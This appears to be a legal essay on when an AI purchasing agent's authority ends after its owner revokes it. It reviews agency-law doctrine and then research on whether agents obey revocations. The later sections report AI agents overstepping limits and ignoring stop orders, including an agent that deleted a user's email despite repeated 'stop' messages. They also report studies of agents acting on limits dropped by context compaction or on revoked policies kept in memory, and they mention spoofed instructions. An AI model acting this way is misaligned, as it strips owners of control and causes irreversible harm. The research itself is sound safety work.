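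The English Court of Appeal made the husband pay, but Higgins shows that its three judges had different reasons. Brett thought the husband's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but still held him liable because when one of two innocent people must suffer for a third person's wrong, the loss should fall on the one whose representation first caused it. Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because the supplier had no notice of the insanity. Bramwell thought that only dementia would have ended it, and there was no evidence of that.

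Kleinberger gives two reasons for making the principal bear such losses. The principal could have prevented the misunderstanding, and ordinary trade would suffer if sellers could not rely on appearances. The first reason explains *Meeker* well. It hardly applies to the husband in *Drew*, who was in a mental home, so that decision has to rest on the second reason or on Brett's point that the husband had opened the credit.

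The same court gave third parties less protection in *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). A client had told his opponent in writing that a firm of solicitors was acting for him, and the court held that his insanity ended the firm's authority before anyone knew of it. The judgments did not mention *Drew*, although counsel had cited it. The third Restatement is closer to *Drew*. Under section 3.08(1), an agent keeps her authority until she has the required notice of the principal's incapacity, and the incapacity does not count against a third party until the third party also has that notice.

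### When the principal has made no manifestation

Estoppel, under section 2.05, covers a principal who has made no manifestation. He is liable if he intentionally or carelessly caused the third party to believe someone was acting for him. He is also liable if he had notice of the belief, and of the risk that people would act on it, and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the third party must have justifiably changed its position to its detriment, for example by shipping goods.

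Suppose an employee of the distributor connects an AI agent to a new supplier's website without permission. The owner sees the confirmations, realises that the supplier thinks the company is buying, and says nothing for a week. Although he never told the supplier anything about the agent, he will probably have to pay for what the supplier shipped that week.

Apparent authority gives both sides an enforceable contract, whereas section 2.05 only makes the principal liable to the third party. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Kleinberger notes that many American courts also require detrimental reliance for apparent authority, and that some call the whole doctrine "agency by estoppel". This requirement may not matter much, since a supplier that has lost nothing rarely has a claim worth pursuing.

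Legal systems outside the common law reach similar results through different rules. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for international contracts, provides in article 2.2.10 of its Principles that the end of an agent's authority does not affect a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. In UNIDROIT's commentary, a company that announced a manager's powers in a local newspaper can withdraw them through a similar notice in the same paper. But a retailer who has repeatedly ordered through a sales representative can still rely on him after his principal's bankruptcy, even if the bankruptcy received the usual official publicity. Under article 2005 of the French code, which Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023) reproduces in its 1804 wording, a principal who notified only the agent cannot use the revocation against third parties who dealt without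 knowing of it. Under the German code, in a translation provided by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, an agent who shows a third party a letter of authorisation keeps her power until she returns the letter to the principal or he has it declared invalid, unless the third party knew or ought to have known that her power had ended.

### What deploying an AI agent conveys

Apparent authority is easier to apply to software than the notice rule for actual authority, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows and because section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor".

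Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a business that puts its branding on a chatbot and gives it an official customer-service role leads customers to rely on what the chatbot tells them. She discusses a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa considers this a fairly easy case because of how the customer behaved. She also relies on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The decision is useful support for her argument, but it rested on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. Neither dispute involved authority that had ended.

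What a supplier can reasonably infer depends on how the distributor set up its AI agent.

An account in the distributor's name indicates that orders placed through it are the distributor's. The supplier may not know whether a person or a program is logged in, and for routine purchases it has little reason to care. A stored card indicates less, because it shows that someone gave the seller a way to take payment but not what the cardholder wants to buy. Card payments also have their own rules on who bears a loss.

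The clearest manifestation is a signed mandate, a digitally signed statement from the principal of what the AI agent may buy, at what price and until when. It serves the same purpose as the collector's letter to the auctioneers. It also limits what the supplier can believe about the agent's authority, because an order above the stated price or after the end date is plainly outside the mandate.

A run of past orders works like the roofing invoices. The distributor's AI agent places 300 orders an hour, so a supplier that has received payment for even one morning's orders has far more past dealings to point to than the roofing firm had. Showing that its own software paid the supplier's invoices and nobody looked at them is unlikely to help the distributor much, since the supplier sees only that the money arrived. A US appeals court was also unsympathetic to an employer who never checked the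 statements while his assistant misused a credit card. But the payments support only orders of the same kind. A supplier that has sold the distributor only $400 lots of flour should ask before it ships a $40,000 oven.

### How much a live credential proves

A working token is weak evidence on its own, because it isn't tied to a particular order and, if it is a bearer token, anyone may be holding it. In an example from Kleinberger, a bank authorizes its branch manager to lend up to $50,000 and supplies printed loan forms marked invalid above $100,000. The manager uses one to lend $75,000. Kleinberger thinks the manager's job and the forms together probably gave him apparent authority for that loan, though his job alone might not have. Likewise, a token is good evidence when it comes with an account in the distributor's name and a history of similar orders the distributor paid for.

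A token is even better evidence of the agent's authority if the distributor can cancel it at any time, because a supplier can then take the fact that it still works as a sign that nothing has changed. Similarly, under the German rule on letters of authorisation, a principal who leaves the letter with his agent bears the risk that she will show it to someone. The inference is weaker if the token lasts a year and the distributor can't cancel it early, because even in the eleventh month it only shows what the distributor wanted when it was issued.

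Leaving a token live can convey authority to the supplier even if the distributor, like many owners, doesn't know which of its tokens are live. The test is what the supplier could reasonably believe, and the supplier can't see what the distributor knows. The distributor is also better placed to keep track of its own tokens.

The supplier's side may also be automated, with a system that accepts an order without anyone on the staff forming a view about it. The belief then has to be one the staff formed earlier, when they opened the account and set the system to accept the token. It is reasonable to carry that belief forward from one order to the next, but only until someone at the supplier has reason to change the settings.

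A supplier's computer can often check with the issuer, within milliseconds, whether a token is still valid. In the running example, this would have made no difference, because the owner sent the AI agent a message but did not cancel its token. A check at 10:01:50 would have returned "valid" and given the supplier even better grounds for believing that the agent had authority.

Suppose instead that the owner cancels the token with its issuer at 10:00:00, but the suppliers' systems check only the expiry time and keep accepting the token until 10:15:00. The AI agent, which never reads its messages, places 75 orders worth $30,000. Checking before each order whether the token had been cancelled would have stopped them all.

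The suppliers can cite *Meeker*, where the court did not require the Mannias to find out whether Liebner still had his job. Kleinberger says a third party has to inquire when a manifestation is ambiguous or the agent does something unusual. Another $400 order is not unusual. If sellers had to confirm every sale with the principal, there would be little point in his using an agent.

That argument depends largely on how hard it is to check whether the agent still has authority. Mrs Mannia had a familiar kind of caller at the door and no quick way to reach an office on Commercial Avenue. A supplier's server can check easily, and in this version the distributor has recorded its revocation where a careful supplier would look. If the supplier knows that the check exists, and the check is reliable and takes almost no effort, relying on the expiry time alone is hard to call reasonable. Section 3.11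 doesn't settle the point, and a court would probably also consider what other suppliers in the trade do.

The supplier doesn't need to check every order, because checking once a minute would limit the distributor's exposure to about five orders, or $2,000. If the issuer's service wrongly reports a cancelled token as valid, the supplier should be able to rely on that report. A small firm that takes orders by email may have no status to check.

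### Orders before and after noon

On the original facts, the distributor probably has to honour every order the two programs placed. The total is $16,000 if the AI agent obeyed the message, or $42,000 if neither program stopped before its token expired. This assumes the sub-agent ordered through the distributor's usual accounts, so that suppliers could trace its authority to the distributor.

| Order | What the supplier had to go on | Can it hold the distributor to the order? |
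|---|---|---|
| AI agent, 10:01:50, $400 | Live token, usual account, usual goods | Yes |
| AI agent, 10:10:00, after reading the message and ignoring it, $400 | The same | Yes |
| AI agent, 10:10:00, a $40,000 oven | Live token, but nothing like its past orders | Probably not, unless it asked first |
| Sub-agent, 10:20:00, $400 | Live token, usual account, usual goods | Yes |
| AI agent, 11:00:00, by email, $400 | Past orders, but an expired token and a new way of ordering | Doubtful |
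| AI agent, 12:05:00, by email, $400 | The owner's notice at noon | No |

The owner's notice at noon came too late to prevent any order placed with a live token. It protects the distributor only against orders that arrive by another route, such as the emails in the table. The 11:00:00 email is the hard case because the supplier had heard nothing from the owner, but the agent's sudden switch from its usual ordering system to email after its token expired was odd enough to justify a phone call.

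The notice also has to reach the right person at each supplier. Kleinberger explains that notice to an employee who has actual or apparent authority to receive it counts as notice to the business, even if the employee doesn't pass it on. If a supplier's sales manager reads the owner's email at noon but forgets to tell the order desk until three, the supplier can't hold the distributor to an order it accepted at one o'clock. If the owner tells only a delivery driver, or forgets to contact the supplier at all, the supplier can probably still rely on the AI agent's apparent authority.

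The notice also doesn't undo earlier contracts. If a supplier accepted an order at 10:20:00 and the goods are still on its loading dock at noon, the owner can ask the supplier to cancel, but it doesn't have to agree.

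## Can software that is not a legal person have notice?

Apparent authority depends on the supplier's beliefs, so a supplier can hold the distributor to an order regardless of what the AI agent knew. But actual authority lasts until the agent has notice of the revocation. To decide whether the AI agent had actual authority to place the order at 10:01:50, a court would have to decide whether it had notice by then, and it isn't obvious that a program can have notice of anything.

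The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and its commentary explicitly excludes software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes its statement that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He calls this the apparent consensus but doubts how firm it is. The quoted sentence begins with "at present", and the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier work on the other side. Fischer, for example, argued in 1997 that if someone uses a computer just as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the computer as an agent.

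Something without a mind can have notice. A company has no mind, yet courts regularly decide what companies knew and when. But a company, unlike a program, is a legal person that can make contracts, owe duties and pay damages.

### If the AI agent is a tool

Many lawyers would say that the distributor's AI agent is a tool, like a franking machine, and that every order it places is the distributor's own act. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes this view in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that it adopted in 2024. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and the drafters avoided calling a system's output a "decision". The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has enacted, likewise treat an "electronic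 agent" as the tool of whoever uses it.

Courts have long enforced contracts made through machines without having to treat the machine as agreeing to anything. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020), in *Quoine v B2C2*, drew on two English examples. In 1971 Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court held that insurers had to honour policies that a shared computer system had issued automatically, even if they did not yet know the policies existed.

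Treating the AI agent as a tool also makes it harder for the distributor to disown an order. A principal can sometimes escape a deal because the agent exceeded its authority, but a tool has no authority to exceed. Kolt quotes Chesterman's worry that letting principals escape this way makes agency law least useful when an AI system is at its fastest and most autonomous.

The software also has no authority to lose, so the owner's message at 10:00:00 is not a revocation. Sending it is more like pressing the stop button on a machine that takes two minutes to halt. All ten orders placed before 10:02:00 are the distributor's own, regardless of when the message arrived.

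The supplier's reasonable belief still counts, because courts generally judge whether a business has agreed to a contract by how its conduct looks to the other side, and the supplier saw no change at 10:01:50.

The Model Law would lead to the same result. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under UNCITRAL's guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The distributor deployed the program and would receive the flour, while the provider only shares control of the settings. These factors point to the distributor even if the owner objects that he was no longer using the program to buy anything after 10:00:00. The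 user doesn't have to know about each action, and can't avoid responsibility just because the outcome was unexpected.

Countries can also enact an optional article 8, which prevents a supplier from relying on an automated order if the distributor shows that it could not reasonably have expected the order and that the supplier knew or should have known this. The ten $400 orders fail the second requirement because nothing about them looked odd, but the order for the $40,000 oven might well qualify.

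The guide leaves the law of agency in place, because the person using a system may be using it on someone else's behalf. If the distributor employed a human buyer who ran the AI agent, the buyer would be the distributor's agent and the program would be her tool. Her authority would end when she had notice of the revocation, regardless of what remained in the program's queue.

The main objection is that a program that picks its own products and suppliers isn't much like a ticket machine. Scherer, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to depart from their instructions. That is a fair point about the oven, where a court needs some way to decide what the distributor had put the program in charge of, but it matters much less for ten orders of the usual kind.

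### Agency law as a guide

Some scholars accept that the program is not legally an agent but still find agency law useful. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and let engineers decide how to meet it. They wouldn't apply the rules directly, because an agency relationship requires mutual consent, which software can't give.

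They do think software can sometimes do better than the legal rule. The law can require a human agent to pass on information, but it relies largely on the threat of liability, and the agent may disobey. Engineers can build a program with little room to disobey. An AI agent also usually acts through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, so it can't buy two pints of blueberries unless the shop's system cooperates. Limits on what the agent may do can therefore be placed outside the program.

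For revocation, this approach turns the notice rule into an engineering requirement, such as making the system check for a stop message before it sends each order. Suppose the AI agent sends its first order after the revocation at 10:00:02 and another every 12 seconds, with the tenth at 10:01:50. A check before each order would have found the message before the second order went out at 10:00:14.

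Kolt also uses agency law to analyse AI agents, though he calls them actors and not mere tools. He uses it to ask what an AI agent is authorised to do, when it should seek the user's consent and whether it may delegate. He argues for dividing liability among the people who design, operate and use the agent. On that approach, a dispute about the queue would mainly be about who could have got the message through sooner.

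This seems right as advice to engineers and legislators, but it doesn't help a judge decide what to do about nine orders that a better design would have prevented. If the judge borrows the notice rule from agency law, somebody still has to decide when the program "knew". Kolt mentions a possible compromise from Chopra and White, under which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. That would be awkward in practice because the supplier can't see how autonomous the distributor's software is, and the distributor may not know either, particularly if the provider recently updated the model.

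### Where the comparison breaks down

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the comparison between AI agents and human agents fails at almost every step. Agency law pairs one principal with one agent, but several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product around it and the user who instructs it. The user can't see or change most of that influence. They also argue that AI agents can't meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that a human agent owes.

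Two of the failures they describe bear directly on notice.

An AI agent cannot reliably identify who is giving it instructions, because it processes all its input through the same model. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which someone obtained administrator access just by using a false display name in a new channel. A stranger might therefore send the distributor's AI agent a convincing fake revocation, or a fake message withdrawing the real one. If notice means that a message from the principal has reached the agent, the agent may be unable to determine whether it has notice.

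AI agents also have an unstable record of what they have taken in. In another case the paper cites, an AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The reverse could happen with a revocation. The distributor's program might read the message at 10:02:00, restart at 10:05:00 without that text in its input, and carry on from its stored instruction to keep the warehouse stocked. A court could say that it had notice throughout, since a human buyer can't recover her authority by forgetting that she lost it. But the word "knows" would no longer describe anything about the program at 10:05:00. (Whether an AI agent obeys a revocation it has read is a separate question, and one that researchers can test.)

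The argument about divided control is less convincing than the others. An employer, a profession and a regulator may all shape how a human agent behaves, yet courts can still identify the principal. A program's lack of awareness need not prevent it from having notice either, because even an unread letter can give a human agent notice. The harder problem is that a program can't be held liable. A human agent who acts without authority has done something wrong and may have to pay for it. Finding that a program's authority ended at 10:00:05 has no such effect unless some person is liable for what the program did next.

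*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, considers treating the company that provides the service as the legal agent. Its example is a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent, and the software is something LitAI uses. The software can't be LitAI's sub-agent either, because a sub-agent must be personally liable to the principal.

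This works well for LitAI, which has promised to represent the author, but it is less clear that it works for the distributor's provider, which may have promised only to keep a program running. Desai and Riedl expect that the terms of service for AI agents will often disclaim perfect operation, and a provider that won't promise its software works is unlikely to accept a fiduciary's duties. The tool view is therefore the best description of the law for an ordinary software subscription. But a provider that has agreed to do the buying is a person that can receive a notice, and there are several established ways to decide when it did.

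### When a message counts as received

Suppose the distributor's provider has agreed to buy on its behalf. The provider is then the legal agent, and the program is the provider's tool. The owner's message sits in a queue on the provider's servers, and no human at the provider ever sees it.

Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the business receives the record when it enters a system that the business has designated or uses for messages of that type, provided the record is in a form the system can process and the business can retrieve it. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which more than 90 countries had enacted by 2024, also has an article on the time of receipt.

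On this test, the provider received the revocation at 10:00:05. The section determines only the time of receipt and leaves its legal effect to other law, but under the Restatement an effective notification is enough to end an agent's authority. The order at 10:00:02 was therefore authorised, but the nine orders from 10:00:14 to 10:01:50, totalling $3,600, were not.

The provider might reply that it couldn't retrieve the message until the program had finished its batch. That reply is weak, because the only obstacle was the provider's own design. The provider has a better reply if its terms tell customers to revoke authority by pressing a stop button on their account page. The owner would then have sent his message to a chat queue that the provider had not designated for revocations.

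The test doesn't work if the distributor runs the program on its own computers, because the message then passes from the distributor to itself and there is no second person to receive it.

Courts faced a similar problem with older machines. In *Brimnes, The Tenax Steamship Co v Brimnes, Owners of*, a 1974 English appeal usually called *The Brimnes*, a ship's owners withdrew it from charterers who had been late in paying for its hire. The owners sent the withdrawal by telex at 5.45 p.m. on 2 April 1970. The charterers' business hours ended at 6 p.m., but nobody saw the telex until the next morning. The court held that the notice took effect when it arrived, because it came at a time and by a means that would normally have brought it to the charterers' attention. They could not rely on their own failure to look at the machine. One judge thought the same would be true of a notice that arrived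 by post at an office closed all day on an ordinary working day.

Software has no closing time, so the distributor's message certainly arrived during business hours. It is less clear when the message would normally have been read. The provider can argue that messages to this program normally wait until the end of a batch, so the program read this one when it should have. If that is right, notice came at 10:02:00 and all ten orders were authorised. The distributor can answer that the court judged the charterers by what a well-run business does, not by their own habits.

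The distributor has a slightly stronger argument. A judge would probably think that a system making a new contract every 12 seconds and spending $2,000 a minute should notice a stop message in less than two minutes, even though that would have been an excellent response time for the charterers' office in 1970.

In *Gisda Cyf v Barratt* (2009), the Court of Appeal distinguished *The Brimnes* and held that an employee's dismissal took effect when she read her employer's letter, on 4 December 2006, rather than when it arrived on 30 November. An employee has no staff to open her post, and she had limited time to challenge the dismissal, but a company whose servers run all night can't rely on either reason.

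### What a diligent organisation would have known

Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US sales law, notice to an organisation takes effect for a particular transaction when it comes to the attention of the individual conducting that transaction. If the organisation is slow to pass the notice on, it takes effect from the time it would have reached that individual had the organisation exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them reasonably well.

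The Code doesn't govern the revocation of an agent's authority, but a court could borrow the idea. It would have to treat the program as the "individual", because no individual conducts the AI agent's transactions. That seems sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the rule by replacing its staff with software. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law already prevents a business from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

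The result then depends on what the court considers a reasonable routine. If it expected something like the immediate delivery that GitHub's toolkit offers, the message would have reached the program before the order at 10:00:14, and nine orders would lack authority, as under the receipt test. If it allowed 30 seconds to deliver a stop message, the provider would have notice at 10:00:35, and the seven orders from 10:00:38 onwards, worth $2,800, would lack authority. If it accepted reading messages between batches, all ten orders would be authorised.

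A court would normally look to trade practice to choose between these, but there may be little of it. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no professional baseline like the one that licensing, malpractice cases and peer review have built for human professions, and that benchmarks rank models without setting standards of conduct. In early cases the court might have to rely on expert witnesses describing a handful of competing products.

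The diligence test is also the only one here that could easily cover the sub-agent. Nobody sent the sub-agent a message, so a test based on what reached its own inbox would leave its authority in place. But the provider is one organisation, so if a reasonable routine would have passed the revocation to every program buying for the distributor, the provider had notice for the sub-agent's orders too. With a 30-second routine, nearly all of the sub-agent's $12,000 of orders would be unauthorised.

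### Whose knowledge counts when a program contracts

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about mistake rather than revocation, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a business "knew" when its software made a contract on its own. B2C2 used software to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. B2C2 had programmed the software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, if the exchange's list of orders was empty or very thin. On 19 April 2017 a fault on the exchange caused this shortage of orders, and the exchange's own system bought ether at about that price for two customers. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that no one would pay such a price except by mistake.

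The court said that for a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. It rejected as artificial Quoine's suggestion that it imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. It found that Mr Boonen, who designed B2C2's software, had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened and had not been trying to exploit a mistake, so the trades stood.

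In response to critics who had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet, the court said the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the particular one. It also said the inquiry runs from programming until the contract is made, so it covers someone who learns of the problem later and leaves the program running to take advantage of it.

The provider's engineers did not know about the distributor's revocation, so on this approach it does not change the status of any of the ten orders. They presumably knew that stop messages would sometimes wait behind a batch of orders. That general knowledge may help to show that the provider designed the system carelessly, but it would be a stretch to call it notice that this customer had withdrawn this permission. If, however, an engineer watching a dashboard sees the owner's message at 10:01:00 and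 lets the program continue, the provider has notice from then, and the five remaining orders, worth $2,000, are unauthorised.

The Singapore Court of Appeal limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, and a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The reasoning may still apply here, because the queue that holds the message until the end of a batch is deterministic, and its designers' intentions explain the whole delay from 10:00:05 to 10:02:00. Inferring a programmer's state of mind from what the program does becomes doubtful only after 10:02:00, when the message has reached the model.

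UNCITRAL considered including a general rule on state of mind in its Model Law. Under the proposal, a person's state of mind about an automated action could be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters dropped the idea, partly because national requirements vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

### The ten orders

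If the provider is the distributor's legal agent, these are the orders for which it lacked actual authority under each test. The last column gives the result if the program never reads the message and keeps ordering until its token expires at 10:15:00, by which time it has placed 75 orders.

| Test | When authority ends | Unauthorised orders if read at 10:02:00 | Unauthorised orders if never read |
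|---|---|---|---|
| The program reads the message | 10:02:00, or never | None | None |
| Receipt under the electronic transactions act | 10:00:05 | 9 ($3,600) | 74 ($29,600) |
| *The Brimnes*, if the message should have been noticed on arrival | 10:00:05 | 9 ($3,600) | 74 ($29,600) |
| *The Brimnes*, if reading between batches is normal | 10:02:00 | None | 65 ($26,000) |
| Due diligence, with 30 seconds allowed for delivery | 10:00:35 | 7 ($2,800) | 72 ($28,800) |
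| *Quoine*, if nobody at the provider learns of the message | Not before the token expires | None | None |

If the program is only the distributor's tool, no row applies and all 75 orders are the distributor's own acts.

The last column shows the best argument against making revocation take effect only when the program reads the message. A program that never checks its queue would keep its authority indefinitely, so the provider with the worst design would be in the strongest position. *Quoine* has the same weakness, because a provider could protect itself by making sure that none of its staff look at the message.

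The case for waiting is also weaker than it is for a human agent. One reason for the notice rule was that a buyer shouldn't become a wrongdoer without knowing it. A program can't be treated unfairly in that way, and although the provider can, it built the queue. Control also favours 10:00:05, because the owner controlled when he sent the message and the provider controlled what happened once it arrived.

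That reasoning fails if the owner chose the delay. A provider might let its customers choose between queued and immediate delivery, as GitHub lets developers do. A distributor that picked queued delivery, perhaps to avoid half-finished batches, would struggle to argue that the provider should have stopped at 10:00:05.

None of this changes what the distributor owes its suppliers, but it matters for any claim the distributor brings against the provider. Those two companies could name an address for stop messages in their contract and agree that a message takes effect 15 seconds after it arrives. The provider's authority would then have ended at 10:00:20, and the eight orders from 10:00:26 onwards would have been unauthorised, whether or not the program had read the message. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in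 Business Transactions*, have begun drafting standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

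## Do AI agents obey a revocation that has reached them?

A contract can set when a stop message ends the provider's authority, but it can't make the program stop. The distributor's AI agent will stop buying only if the revocation is in the text its model reads before the next order, and if the model gives it more weight than the standing instruction to keep the warehouse stocked. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the best models usually do give the revocation more weight. More often, the agent fails to stop because the revocation isn't in the text the model reads, since the software around the model may have dropped it by then.

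### Where a revocation can get lost

A language model keeps no record between calls, so the host program resends the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls each time. This text is the model's context, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in fragments of words, which they call tokens (unrelated to the tokens used as credentials). A window of 128,000 fragments holds a little under 100,000 English words.

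A busy purchasing agent could fill its context window quite fast. If each order added 1,000 fragments, the distributor's agent would add 100,000 in 20 minutes. Before the window fills, many host programs compact the context, which means a model summarises the history and the program continues from the summary alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, explain that these summaries are meant to keep the task going, so they favour objectives, progress and next steps. A summary could therefore leave out "Stop buying" more easily than "Keep the warehouse stocked", which is an objective.

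Many AI agents also have an external memory, a database where they store facts and later search for those similar to the question at hand. This memory outlasts any one session, so an agent can retrieve a permission in June that it stored in March. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such memory, describes agents that hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism to detect the lapse.

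An agent can also have a withdrawal in its context and still follow an earlier grant. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code by giving each a harmless maintenance task on a server that displayed a notice denying access to AI agents. All three stopped. When the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, included a claim that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o stopped only 20% of the time, while the other two still stopped every time. GPT-4o is an old model, and a server notice that contradicts a prompt isn't quite the same as an owner who changes his mind. But the distributor's agent faces much the same conflict at 10:02:00, when its context holds both a permission and a later refusal.

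### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an OpenClaw agent on her email. She had tried the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost that instruction and began deleting her email.

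Yue's screenshot shows what she typed from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands, one labelled a "nuclear option" for trashing everything before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, but the agent's own later message, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, put the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

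The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as one event, but it involved two failures. Yue had never authorized the agent to delete anything, so what compaction dropped was a limit on its original authority, not a revocation. Her messages from 6:01 onwards were much closer to a revocation, and compaction doesn't explain why they had no effect.

At least three explanations are possible. The messages may have waited in a queue, since OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes settings under which a message waits until the current run ends. They may have reached the model, which continued anyway. Or the program may not have recognised them as commands. OpenClaw aborts a run when the user sends certain exact phrases, and all three of Yue's are on the current list. But the release notes for version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw (2026) published just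 after the incident, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as additions, so the program probably treated at least two of her messages as ordinary chat. The public record doesn't show what happened to them after that.

The compaction explanation also leaves some questions unanswered. Yue told another user that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her calling this "the part I haven't figured out yet". When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer is poor evidence that compaction hadn't removed the instruction, because her question repeated it and a language model can agree with a statement it has just read.

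### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review and told it not to act until instructed to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it and sent the agent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

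The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%), so the missing instruction accounted for most of the deletions. But when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary described the job as deleting email, and the agent sometimes followed that description despite the reminder.

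Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found almost the same split across seven models and 1,323 test runs. The models never broke the rules in their context before compaction, but broke them 30% of the time afterwards. The rate after compaction was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for widely shared safety norms. A model might refuse to leak card numbers even after losing the rule against it, because its training also discourages leaks. But its training gives it no reason to refuse to buy flour, so a distributor can't rely on that safeguard if the summary drops a revocation.

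Summaries vary widely in how many limits they keep. In Wang and colleagues' larger test, the summarising programs kept an average of 17% of the limits that the researchers had planted in long contexts. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best condition and 6.7% in its worst. One method that kept only the five most recent turns lost almost all the limits planted earlier. On one dataset, programs kept about 90% of the limits in contexts of 10,000 fragments and fewer as the contexts grew.

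Developers may not notice when compaction drops a revocation, because ordinary tests measure whether the agent finishes its task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forced compaction barely changed the scores of models with very large context windows. In records of real programming sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. A revocation tells the agent what to leave alone, so it is among the instructions more likely to be dropped.

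The repair looks simple. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that collects the user's limits separately and adds them back after each summary, and it preserved over 90% of them. Chen's version, which pins the rules in place, needed about 47 fragments of text and brought violations back to zero in the main test, although Chen also reports cases where it fails. A distributor would want to know what its provider pins. If the program pinned "you may buy from our regular suppliers" but left the later revocation to be summarized, it would make matters worse by preserving the permission when the revocation could be lost.

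### Revoked policies that come back from memory

After the deletions, OpenClaw's agent told Yue that it had saved her rule to memory. Saving a new rule doesn't necessarily remove the old one. Many memory systems mark a contradicted fact as invalid but keep it, so that people can check what the system had stored on a given date. Shen and colleagues call this soft revocation, and tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the old fact.

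In one experiment, five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) held both a revoked policy and its replacement. In one of the nine scenarios, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement forbade this. In each scenario, an agent received an ordinary question on the subject, searched the memory, and chose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old policy had allowed. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, ran each scenario ten times.

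Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter for expired records switched off both returned policies that the researchers had verifiably marked as revoked. They did so for all 81 pairings of scenario and model, and always ranked the revoked policy above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti and 341 of 810 with mem0, or 43.1% of all 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. The more capable models did no better as a group.

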